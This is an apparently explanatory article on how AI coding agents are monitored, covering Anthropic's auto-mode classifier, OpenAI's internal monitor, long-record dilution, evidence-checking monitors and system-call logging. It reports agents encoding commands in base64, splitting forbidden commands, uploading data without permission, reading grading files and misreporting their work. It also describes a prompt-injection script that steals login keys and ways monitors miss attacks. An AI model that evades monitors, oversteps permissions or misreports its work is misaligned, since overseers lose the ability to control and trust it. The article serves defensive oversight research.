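Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, which works in its own session, where the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. If the first agent writes "Delete db-7, which is retired", the subagent's record seems to show a user naming the database and asking for its deletion. A classifier that read only this record would have no basis for blocking the deletion.

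Anthropic therefore runs the classifier before the subagent starts. At that point, the classifier still has the real user's messages, which show that the user asked only to cut storage costs. While the subagent works, the classifier checks its actions by the usual rules. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews all of the subagent's actions and its final report, in case a prompt injection redirected it partway through. If this review flags a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report to the first agent but puts a warning at the top.

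The final review comes too late to prevent a deletion, so the check at the start matters most for db-7. That check can establish whether the user wanted the deletion, but not whether the first agent got the words "which is retired" from the runbook or guessed. Unless the subagent opens the runbook itself, it also has to rely on the first agent's claim.

### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

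On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since done the same on its other plans. By mid-August, users were approving 97% of permission requests. To find out how much approving these requests themselves protected users, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

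The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would still have let 110 dangerous commands through, only six fewer than auto mode alone. The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

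The testers were in a test environment and may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. Anthropic also reports no figure from this study for harmless commands, so the number of unnecessary refusals that came with either result is unknown. A more important limitation, for the question of unread context, is that these commands were obviously dangerous. Deleting db-7 looks like routine maintenance, and a classifier that catches 89% of obvious dangers may catch far fewer mistakes that depend on what a runbook says.

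Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode at the time, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of this gap.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that a business depends on. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Such a reviewer can open the runbook and check which programs still use db-7. The classifier can't do either, and the study suggests that a person who is just clicking through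 requests won't.

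## OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents, which is given the full record

OpenAI's monitor would have the runbook page that the agent read, which Claude Code's classifier lacks when it judges the db-7 deletion. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that checks the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor receives everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, tool calls and tool results. At the time, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI counted among its most powerful models. OpenAI staff added that other monitors, including older models, also read every session, which offers some protection if a model covers for a copy of itself.

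Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) collected what OpenAI and Anthropic have published, and report in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that both companies give the monitors of their internal agents the full conversation. Anthropic's monitor, which reads sessions afterwards, therefore sees the tool results that Anthropic hides from the classifier that approves commands in auto mode. This exposes the monitor to prompt injection in a way that the classifier isn't exposed.

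OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest comes mainly from custom or local setups, which OpenAI said it was working to include. The 99.9% figure measures how many sessions reach the monitor, which can still miss an important line in a session it receives.

The monitor can't stop a command, because it reads sessions after they end. Help Net Security reports a delay of about 30 minutes, and OpenAI says it sends the more severe cases to a person within that time. Carlucci and colleagues count roughly 1,000 escalations of moderate severity in five months, or about 45 a week.

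### What the monitor found

To get past monitors, some agents encoded their commands in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Others split a forbidden command into harmless-looking pieces, called other copies of the same model to get around a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an automated loop asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began writing instructions to its supposed user, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion.

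OpenAI concluded that its models were too eager to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal, especially when the request unintentionally encouraged this. As of March, it had not detected any sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance in real use.

A monitor can recognise most of this misbehaviour without checking whether any document is true, as with the agents that planned to cheat on their tests. Tool results can still help it interpret a command. Programmers use base64 for ordinary reasons, so an encoded command proves little by itself. But if an earlier tool result shows that a filter blocked the same command in plain text, the monitor has good evidence that the agent was trying to get around the filter.

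OpenAI also reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently, as well as other cases. This is a weak test for mistakes that depend on unread context, because employees would rarely notice them either, as with Anthropic's set of overeager actions. OpenAI also acknowledges that its coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards and might try to change them.

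### A complete record of a mistaken deletion

Suppose an OpenAI-style monitor reads the session in which the agent deletes db-7. The record begins with the request, "Cut our storage costs." Next come the whole runbook page, which lists db-7 as retired, and the agent's reasoning, which cites the page correctly. The record ends with the delete command and a message confirming the deletion. It includes everything the agent saw and did, and the reasoning is faithful.

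But the runbook is out of date, and the billing system still writes to db-7 at 2 a.m. every day. If the runbook had been right, the record would have been identical, including the confirmation message. By Xu's bound, no monitor can score above 50% at telling these two cases apart.

The record's only information about outside systems is what the agent found out, so the record has the least of it in the sessions that need checking most. A company could have the monitor flag every case where an agent deletes a database without checking which programs use it, and accept that many of the flagged deletions will be harmless.

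| Missing from a full record | How it could matter for db-7 | What the monitor could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A file the agent never opened | A page about the billing migration says that billing hasn't moved yet | The runbook links to the page, and the agent didn't follow the link |
| An earlier session | Last week, another agent pointed the invoice program at db-7 because a different disk was full | Nothing, if it reads each session separately |
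| The state of an outside system | Billing writes to db-7 every night | The agent never asked which programs use it |

Adding the earlier sessions to the monitor's input might not be enough. *The Oversight Gap* discusses an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an attacker spread a hidden task over several sets of code changes. Such attacks could still evade monitors that had more of the raw history. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did much better, and adding it to a group of monitors cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%. The invoice program would be harder to catch this way, because an employee who moves it to a disk with free space does nothing suspicious.

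Text can also drop out of a long session when the agent replaces its earlier work with a summary. Suppose the user wrote near the start, "Leave anything that billing touches alone", and the summary kept only the aim of cutting storage costs. If the monitor also receives the original text, it can flag a deletion that breaks the restriction, even though the agent's later reasoning is honest. If it receives only the agent's current context, it lacks the restriction too. OpenAI's description, "everything the agent saw", implies that the monitor receives the original text. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI also runs a check when an agent summarises its work. This is a good time for a check because the original text and the summary both still exist.

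Even a late warning can be useful. If the agent deletes db-7 at 3:00 p.m. and a reviewer learns of it at 3:30, the company has more than ten hours before billing next needs the database, and can restore it if its storage system keeps deleted data for a day. The delay may do more harm when the agent changes code because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, the monitor's risk score may arrive after the company has reviewed the changes or merged them into the shared code.

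### Whether the monitor takes in what it receives

So far the monitor has read every line it was sent, and read it well. On long sessions, that is a strong assumption.

Xu tested it by placing the data-leak question inside an agent session full of tool calls and results. The assistant stated the personal detail halfway through and then went on with other work. Monitors that saw only one session scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length from 2 to 64 turns. Longer sessions couldn't lower their scores, because even the shortest gave them no evidence to judge by.

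Longer sessions did hurt some monitors that had everything they needed, including a second run and a rule for comparing the two runs. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, five of the seven models held steady or improved by up to nine points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. The average for all seven is misleading because it falls smoothly with length, and no single model behaved like that. Xu could not have identified the two models from their scores on short sessions, so a developer would have to test each monitor at the session lengths it will be used on.

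Real coding sessions can be far longer than 64 turns. Researchers on an Anthropic fellowship noted that records often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of agent monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. They gave long records to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an instruction similar to one Anthropic uses for its offline monitoring. They adjusted the instruction for each model until that model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless records.

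In one test, the agent maliciously switched off a firewall. When the researchers put 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work in front of that session, the models missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as before. In another test, the researchers added an obvious attack, such as an instruction to send the user's data to an outside address, to one of the agent's routine commands. All three models caught these attacks much less often in long records, and did worst when the attack was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens of harmless work before the firewall attack and 100,000 after it, a model that answered without first reasoning caught 5% of attacks. Opus 4.6 did much better when it could reason at length.

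These results are directly relevant to the system OpenAI described, because it used GPT-5.4. They don't give that system's miss rate, because OpenAI uses several monitors and may prepare long records differently. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may handle long records better.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied why harmless text makes a monitor miss things. They tested 15 guardrails, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. They hid a short unsafe passage in harmless text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. In a control test, they replaced the harmless text with more copies of the unsafe passage.

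| Material around the unsafe passage | Caught at 256 words | Caught at 32,768 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia text | 76% | 25% |
| More copies of the passage | 85% | 68% |
| Computer code (six guardrails, smaller sample) | 84% | 49% |

The texts in the first two rows are equally long, but the loss is 51 points in one and 18 in the other. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, meaning that the unsafe passage made up a shrinking share of the text. Chen and colleagues also measured attention, roughly the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in six of the guardrails. In the longest texts, the unsafe passage received a third to a fifth of the attention it received in short texts.

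Guardrails are smaller than the models that AI companies use to monitor agents, and judging a passage is different from judging an action. The guardrails' results also varied widely. WildGuard fell from 86% to almost nothing, while an open model from OpenAI fell only from 84% to 69%. Still, the pattern matches the one in the agent records.

### Reading a long record in segments

If dilution causes the misses, a monitor should do better on shorter stretches of text. Chen and colleagues cut each text into segments of 64 to 512 words, depending on the text's length. The guardrail judged each segment separately, and the whole text was flagged if any segment was. For six guardrails, the average F1 score rose from 64.9 to 82.0. (F1 combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of flags that were correct, and 100 is perfect.) Guardrails that already handled long texts well gained little.

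Every extra segment is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and a session has 30 of them. If its errors are independent, it will flag about 26% of harmless sessions, more than human reviewers could handle. The segments therefore have to be short enough to prevent dilution but long enough to limit false alarms.

The researchers on the Anthropic fellowship instead had their monitor read the record from the beginning at several points during the session, so that a new action was always near the end of what it read. More frequent readings caught more attacks but used many more tokens. In a session with 600 actions of 1,000 tokens each, a single reading at the end takes 600,000 tokens, a reading after every fiftieth action takes 3.9 million, and a reading after every action takes about 180 million. The monitor would need less computation if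 it reused the results for text it had already processed.

Another method, which used less compute, was to insert a reminder after each tool call telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. This helped with the obvious attacks but not with the firewall attack when 300,000 tokens of harmless work lay on either side of it. Further training made GPT-4.1 much better at spotting attacks like those it had trained on, but did not clearly improve its performance on the firewall sessions.

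Splitting the record into segments creates a new problem when the agent's reasoning refers to earlier material. The agent might open the runbook near the start of a long session and delete db-7 several hours later. If these events fall into different segments, the monitor can read the entire record and still judge the deletion without the runbook entry, just as a monitor that never received the entry would.

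Chen and colleagues' test doesn't expose this problem, because each hidden passage was unsafe by itself. The fellowship researchers also tested only attacks that occupied a short stretch of the record, and they expect attacks spread over a whole session to be even harder to detect. When an agent misreads a runbook, the evidence is spread out in the same way, with a harmless-looking command in one place and the text that shows it is wrong in another. Rereading the record from the beginning keeps the runbook entry in the monitor's input, but by the time of the deletion, the entry may be in the middle of a very long record, where these monitors missed the most.

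A program could search the session's earlier tool results for "db-7", using the same kind of search that could supplement an agent's quotations. The monitor would then read the segment that contains the deletion, plus a few lines from much earlier in the session.

### What reaches a human reviewer

According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, human reviewers examine the activity that monitors flag and judge whether it is concerning. They see only a small part of what the agents did. In the typical arrangement that Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct, one monitor flags sessions, a second stage filters the flags and summarises those that remain, and a small team examines a minority of cases in depth. At Anthropic, people review about thirty summaries a week.

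The db-7 deletion might never get that far, because the runbook page in the record supports it. Suppose the monitor does flag it because the agent never checked which programs were connected. The summary might read "Agent deleted a database listed as retired, in line with the user's request to cut costs." This is accurate, and a reviewer with thirty summaries to read would probably close the case. Summaries tend to describe what happened, so this one omits the missing check that caused the flag.

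Some evidence shows how much a summary can leave out, though it concerns the reports that agents write about their own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, with about 356,000 tool calls. The agent's final message referred to roughly one action in eleven. A language model used to reconstruct the kinds of action in the session from that message alone recovered about a fifth of the log.

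A useful summary has to omit most of the detail, so these numbers aren't alarming in themselves. It is more worrying that the summaries were no fuller in sessions that people later had to correct. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the agents' final messages with the plans they had stated earlier. The further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. An agent that planned to check db-7's connections but skipped the check might therefore write a report that makes the omission hard to notice.

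A monitor that reads the full log may still accept claims that the log doesn't support. In the same study, a language model judged whether the actions in the log supported the claims in the agent's message, and the researchers then judged 99 of these claims by hand. They found 63 unsupported, of which the model had accepted 37. Its balanced accuracy against the human labels was about 61%. The researchers had picked the 99 claims to cover each kind of verdict, so this isn't an error rate for ordinary sessions. Because they had so little trust in the model's verdicts, they didn't use them to draw conclusions about how often agents make false claims.

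### Reviewers and the agent's own explanation

People who review an agent's work may be too trusting for another reason. The analysis by Carlucci and colleagues at Oxford and SaferAI, which Help Net Security reported, examined the information a reviewer has when deciding whether to accept an agent's code: the developer's endorsement, the code with the agent's explanation, and the company's standing rules. The monitor's risk score would be a fourth source, but it may come too late.

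Carlucci and colleagues argue that reading the agent's explanation before or alongside the code anchors the reviewer's judgement. They expect this to affect careful reviewers too, and don't attribute it to haste.

Suppose the agent submits a clean-up script with the note "Removes db-7, which the runbook lists as retired." The reviewer confirms that the script matches the note, deleting db-7 and nothing else, and approves it without checking what the runbook says. The company could show reviewers the command before the explanation and ask them what would have to be true for it to be safe. That would at least prompt a reviewer to consider who uses db-7, though Carlucci and colleagues didn't test this change.

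Carlucci and colleagues base their case for anchoring on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which analysts use to find how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a failure. Its designers meant it for work that analysts can observe directly, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. They say only the developers have the data to show how strong the effect is. The experiments in which explanations made language models accept more wrong answers make the effect plausible, but they didn't involve people reviewing code.

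The same analysis describes how oversight could weaken gradually. A company may drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave its review requirements unchanged while the volume of agent-written code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but each makes it less likely that somebody will notice a mistake. A new model can weaken oversight immediately, because the company tuned its monitor to the old model's behavior.

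Agents also write much of the documentation that people later use to check them. Suppose an agent updated the runbook last month and marked db-7 as retired because it found no recent activity in one log. The agent that deletes the database cites this entry, the monitor finds it in the record, and a careful reviewer who opens the runbook finds it there too. All three are relying on the first agent's guess. The reviewer might learn from the page's edit history who wrote the entry, but would have to check the database's connections to find out whether it was right.

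## Monitors that can open the files and inspect the environment themselves

Even a full record shows only what the agent chose to look at, so the most direct fix is to let the monitor inspect the environment itself. It could open the runbook, read the page's edit history and query the database server to find which programs use db-7. A monitor with this access works much like an agent, because it issues its own tool calls and decides from each result what to look at next.

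### Checking a claim step by step

A procedure assembled from several recent systems has five steps.

1. The monitor lists the claims that the action depends on. *TRACER* (2026) describes a way to do this for an agent's answers. Each sentence becomes a separate claim, linked to the tool result behind it and labelled as a quotation, a compression or an inference.
2. The monitor works out where it could check each claim. The reasoning often names a file. If it doesn't, the monitor has to ask what evidence would exist if the claim were false.
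3. A program fetches that material by a route the agent doesn't control. In the system that *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* describes, each claim comes with a locator, such as a tool-call identifier or the path to a stored value. The verifier uses it to retrieve the source from the recorded session or from the environment.
4. The monitor compares the claim with the source. In the same system, a program settles whatever it can mechanically, such as whether a tool call happened or whether a stored value equals the expected one. A language model checks whether the source supports the claim, in a separate call that leaves out the earlier investigation.
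5. The monitor returns a verdict on each claim (supported, contradicted or unresolved) with the passage it relied on, so that a person can check the verdict too.

The route in step 3 matters because an agent can create its own source. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine. The agent uploaded the data to a public website without permission, only so that its browser tool would have an address to cite. A monitor that only followed the citation would have found a page that supported the agent's answer.

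Some evidence also deserves more trust. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) calls evidence hard if a program can confirm it without trusting anything the model wrote, and soft if it depends on the model's own text. Rerunning a test or comparing two snapshots of a database gives hard evidence. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) applies a similar idea to shopping agents. A program works out what the customer's basket contains by replaying the successful tool results in order, and a language model judges only what the program can't determine from those results, such as the quality of the agent's replies.

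Suppose the monitor runs the five steps at 3 p.m., when the agent has decided to delete db-7 but hasn't yet run the command. The agent's reasoning makes three claims, and the monitor checks the second in two ways.

| Claim | What the monitor opens | What it finds | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The runbook lists db-7 as retired | The runbook page and its edit history | The entry says "retired"; another agent wrote it last month | Supported, but only as a report of what the page says |
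| Nothing uses db-7 | The list of connections open now | No connections | Unresolved |
| Nothing uses db-7 | The connection log for the past week | The billing system connects at 2 a.m. every day | Contradicted |
| Deleting db-7 will save storage | The size of the database | It takes up a lot of space | Supported |

A monitor that checked only the open connections could easily approve the deletion, because billing connects for just a few minutes at night. Even a week's log could miss a program that runs once a quarter, so the monitor should include the period it checked in its verdict.

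### How much access helps a judge

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of this kind of access. The researchers collected 516 recorded agent runs, some successful and some not, on 155 tasks that involved searching the web, working with files and databases, and editing office documents. Language models judged the runs from the record alone, and two of the models also judged them with tools. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers rebuilt the agent's final environment by repeating its actions. The judge could then open the files or query the database as the agent had left them.

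With access, the average F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. F1 here measures how well a judge recognises successful runs, but a monitor mainly has to recognise bad ones. Shi and colleagues also report both error rates, which can be used to calculate balanced accuracy. Average balanced accuracy rose from 61% to 73% for GPT-5-mini and from 65% to 75% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows three of the seven kinds of task.

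| Judge and task | Failed runs wrongly passed, without and with access | Successful runs wrongly failed, without and with access | Balanced accuracy, without and with access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, files | 42%, 38% | 34%, 25% | 62%, 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, databases | 46%, 35% | 26%, 29% | 64%, 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, spreadsheets | 37%, 9% | 35%, 25% | 64%, 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, files | 50%, 49% | 30%, 9% | 60%, 71% |
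| DeepSeek-V3.2, databases | 70%, 57% | 11%, 6% | 59%, 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, spreadsheets | 33%, 19% | 28%, 21% | 69%, 80% |

The file and database tasks are the closest to the db-7 case. Even with access, both judges passed more than a third of the failed runs on these tasks. On file tasks, access mostly stopped DeepSeek from rejecting good work, but DeepSeek still passed about half of the failed runs.

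DeepSeek's errors on file tasks rarely came from failing to inspect the environment. About 56% came from misreading a tool's output and 37% from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge compared the files, found all seven pairs and considered the correct, strict reading of the instruction. It still passed the run because it called the agent's reading "defensible and consistent".

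A more capable judge should make fewer mistakes like this. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 75.1 without access, higher than GPT-5-mini's score with it, and all three models are now well behind the best available. But access doesn't help every model on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on web searches and slides with access, but its F1 score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, since GPT-5-mini did better at a medium setting than at a high one.

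The judges in this experiment inspected what remained after the agent had finished. That works for a spreadsheet but not for a deleted database.

### Decisions that the agent never explained

The five-step procedure starts from the agent's claims, so it can miss a decision that the agent made without comment. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitors find such decisions in software projects. It has three parts of 100 cases each.

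- SpecGAP: the researchers deleted requirements from a project's description and left the code unchanged. The monitor has to notice behaviour that the code settles but the description leaves open, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- SilentSwap: the description is complete, but the researchers made five changes to the code that depart from it and still pass the existing tests. One such change replaces exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning, so the resulting score no longer measures what the description says it does.
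- FeedbackTrace: the cases are real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to name the decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm. In one session, the agent's clean-up put saved data at risk although the user wanted to keep it.

The monitor can search the project and open its files in SpecGAP and SilentSwap, but in FeedbackTrace it has only the session record. Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They also tested a program that groups related pieces of the code or session record, links the groups, and gives the monitor the result along with the original text. The table gives averages over the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

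| Part | Finding the decision, with raw and with organised material | Locating the evidence, with raw and with organised material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpecGAP | 35, 40 | 39, 48 |
| SilentSwap | 41, 44 | 41, 56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 42, 47 | 51, 56 |

Each row is scored by its own rule, so the rows aren't comparable. For SilentSwap, a monitor gets no credit for finding the changes in a project unless it fully describes at least four of the five. With the raw files, Kimi K3 scored 69 on that measure and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 12.5. Sun and colleagues ran all the monitors with reasoning switched off or set low, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

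Organising the material helped monitors locate evidence more than it helped them interpret it. On SilentSwap, monitors improved by 15 points at locating the changed code and by 3 points at explaining what had changed.

All the cases behind these scores contained something to find. In a separate test with three of the models, half the cases contained nothing the user needed to know. On FeedbackTrace, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions that deserved attention but also 88% of those that didn't, for a balanced accuracy of 51%. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 reached 55%. On SilentSwap, where they could compare a written description with the code, the three models scored between 66% and 74%. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to file access, but a clear standard to compare against probably helps. With the organised material, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 rose above 80% on SilentSwap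 and to 64% and 69% respectively on FeedbackTrace.

Sun and colleagues then examined why monitors still failed when given the organised material. On FeedbackTrace, the monitor's input contained the relevant events in every failure. On SilentSwap, the monitor had the relevant code in view in 69–77% of the failures, and had failed to open the right file in only 6–9%. The monitor usually had the evidence but misjudged it, as with DeepSeek's mistakes on file tasks.

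Access is most clearly useful when a success message is misleading. In a small demonstration, Sun and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, do five research tasks, once with a set of review tools and once without. One task required a live check of an outside service. The check reported four passes out of four, and without the tools Codex told the user that it had verified the service. With them, it inspected the check's code and the record of operations, found that the program had reused a stored response and sent no live requests, and corrected its report. Because each task had only one run with the tools and one without, the demonstration can't show how often such a review would work.

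### What the agent's own log leaves out

A monitor that checks claims against the agent's log relies on an incomplete record. If a command starts a script, the log has one line for it, no matter how many files the script reads or computers it contacts.

Bühler and colleagues show how this could hide a theft. In their example, an agent follows written instructions to check a bibliography for made-up references. An attacker has added a step that tells the agent to refresh a cache by running a script called sync_cache.sh. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside address and then carries out the ordinary validation. The agent's log contains one command, which finished without an error. The agent could honestly write "I refreshed the cache", and even a monitor with the full record would see nothing wrong.

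AgentSpy records system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the calls made by the agent and by every program the agent starts. The agent has no part in writing this record. In the example, the calls show a program opening the private key and then connecting to the attacker's address.

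Bühler and colleagues tested it on five tasks with malicious scripts, each from a different category of attack, and ran each task five times. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs. Fixed rules, such as an alert for any program that opens a private key, caught 14 of the 18. They raised no false alarms in the seven runs where the agent didn't carry out the attack or in 25 more runs with the malicious instruction removed.

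All four misses came from the same attack. The script added an attacker-controlled address to the project's Git settings, which determine where code is uploaded. The change stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and nobody uploaded anything during the run. The operating system's record contained the change, but no general rule could identify it as wrong, because adding an address is often legitimate.

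The same records show that a correct result can hide problems in how the agent worked. Bühler and colleagues looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. In 16 of them (18%), the agent did something unrelated to the task in at least one run, most often contacting a service it didn't need. In six, it read the files used to grade it.

Operating-system records would help only a little with db-7. They could show whether the agent opened a local copy of the runbook, which would expose a guess made without opening it, but not which entry the agent read. AgentSpy leaves out the very frequent calls that read from a file already open. If db-7 is on another computer, the records from the agent's machine would show a connection to that computer but little about what happened there. Billing's nightly writes don't pass through the agent's machine, so the monitor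 would need a log from the database server to see them.

These records can also mislead a monitor that treats every unusual access as misconduct. A program that opens a key file may be stealing the key or using it to log in, as the user asked. The monitor still has to compare the access with the agent's instructions, and it can do that better if the reasoning explains what the agent was trying to do.

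### Showing the evidence to a person

A person may have to act on the evidence a monitor gathers. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, studied how to present evidence to people who check the work of web agents. Across 96 recorded tasks, the agents took about 12 steps and visited about five pages per task, but only three steps and two pages mattered for checking the answer. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out those pages, reopens them as live web pages with the agent's filters and searches still in place, and highlights the relevant passages. Judged against human annotations, it found 86% of the pages that mattered, and 80% of the pages it selected were relevant.

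One task was to find the cheapest student flat in Detroit. The agent set the student filter and the price order correctly but searched in Highland Park, a separate city. A user of HANSEL could see the wrong location highlighted on the page and change it there without restarting the search.

Zhang and colleagues asked 14 people to check eight of an agent's answers each, half of them wrong, and to submit the right answer for each task. Participants used HANSEL for half of the tasks and had the agent's answer with links to its sources for the other half. They could view the agent's list of steps in both conditions.

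| Measure | Answer and links | HANSEL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time, when the person got it right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right answers overall | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Right answers when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Right answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL made people faster by a statistically significant margin, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. When the agent was wrong, people gave 19 right answers out of 28 with HANSEL, compared with 17 without it. They had to find the correct answer themselves, which is harder than rejecting a wrong one. Their confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues saw some participants check only that the agent had taken the expected steps, then accept the answer without asking whether those steps were right.

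For a reviewer of the db-7 deletion, a display like this would open the runbook at the right entry and highlight "retired". That would save time but could make the reviewer more confident in a mistake. HANSEL selects from pages that the agent visited, so the display would not show that the agent never checked for connections to db-7. The company could add an empty panel labelled "programs using db-7: not checked", or have the monitor run the query and fill in the result. Zhang and colleagues note that if an agent answers from memory without opening any page, the display shows no evidence, which a user can notice.

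### The price of looking things up

A monitor that can inspect the environment does more work than one that only reads. Shi and colleagues ran their full comparison on just two models because of the cost. They found that judges did better when they could take more turns in the environment, and that the first few extra turns helped most. A company could therefore limit each check to a few turns and still expect much of the benefit.

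A monitor could also inspect the environment only for actions that need it. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) uses a verifier that first reads the record and decides, giving a reason, whether it needs hidden information about where something came from. It makes its judgement after any retrieval. However, a confident explanation from the agent may persuade the monitor that it doesn't need to look. A fixed rule is safer for actions that nobody can undo. For example, the rule could require the monitor to always read the connection log before an agent deletes a database.

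Such a rule makes the agent wait, which may take seconds for a log query but minutes for a monitor that has to explore an unfamiliar project. A wait of minutes is tolerable before a deletion but annoying before every small edit. Recording system calls appears to slow the agent little. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in any of 12 comparisons, though with ten runs in each condition they could have detected only a large one.

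Privacy is a harder problem because a monitor that can open anything the agent can open doubles the number of systems with access to customer records. The company can limit what the monitor receives. To find out whether anyone uses db-7, the monitor needs only the names of the programs that connect to it and the times they connect, not the billing records. The query could run on the database server and return only that list.

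Access to files also exposes the monitor to hostile text again, which Anthropic avoids by keeping tool results away from its classifier. A monitor that browses freely may come across planted instructions that the agent never read. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* tells its verifier to treat everything in the record and in any retrieved material as evidence, and never as instructions. Such a prompt helps but can't guarantee compliance. Limiting the monitor's permissions offers firmer protection. If its account can read but can't write, delete or send anything outside the company, a planted instruction could still corrupt a verdict but couldn't make the monitor do much else. Mechanical checks avoid that risk too, because a program that compares two dates can't follow instructions written in a file.

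### When the file has changed since the agent read it

A file can change after an agent reads it but before the agent acts, a weakness that security researchers call time-of-check to time-of-use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) looked for this weakness in 66 realistic tasks in which an agent takes at least two dependent steps, such as reading a calendar and then booking a meeting. In 56 of them, a change between the steps could have made the agent act on outdated information.

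A monitor that checks the agent adds another delay. If the agent reads the runbook at 2:40 p.m., somebody then edits the entry, and the monitor opens it at 3:00, the monitor reads a different version from the one the agent read.

| Entry at 2:40 | Entry at 3:00 | Verdict from the current page alone | What a copy from 2:40 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retired | In use by billing | The agent misread the page or made the claim up | The agent read the page correctly, and the page has changed |
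| In use by billing | Retired | The agent's claim is correct | The agent misread the page, or misreported it |

In the upper example, the monitor is right to stop the deletion but blames the agent for an error it didn't make. In the lower example, the monitor misses a real error. It should also find out who edited the runbook there, since an agent with permission to change it could have done so. The monitor needs the old version of the runbook to judge the agent and the current version to judge the action.

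The simplest solution is for the system that delivers the file to save a copy each time the agent opens one. If copies would take up too much space or hold private data for too long, the system can save a content hash instead. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents (64 characters with SHA-256, whatever the file's size). Identical files always have the same hash, and in practice changing even one letter produces a different one. If the hash from 2:40 matches the hash of the page at 3:00, the monitor is reading the same text the agent received. If they differ, the hash doesn't show what changed, but the monitor can hash each earlier version in the page's edit history until it finds the match.

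*Actions with Receipts* (2026) extends this to single claims. Its system stores the hash of the source, the position of the passage and the quoted words, so that someone can repeat the check later. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* protects the log itself by chaining the hashes of successive events, so that altering an old event invalidates every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate all the hashes, so the company should keep the latest one where the agent can't reach it.

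A copy or hash of the runbook can prove only what the page said. Comparing hashes of the database's tables over time is more informative. If Tuesday's hash differs from Monday's, something has written to the tables, but a program that only reads them would not change the hash.

A short delay also remains between the monitor's approval and the deletion. The company can shorten it by having the delete command repeat the most important checks just before it runs, and abort if the runbook's hash has changed or a new program has connected. It could also take db-7 offline for a few weeks before letting anyone delete it. Billing's next write, at 2 a.m., would then fail, but all the data would still be there.

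## Monitorability tests and disclosure proposals, and whether they would reveal missing context

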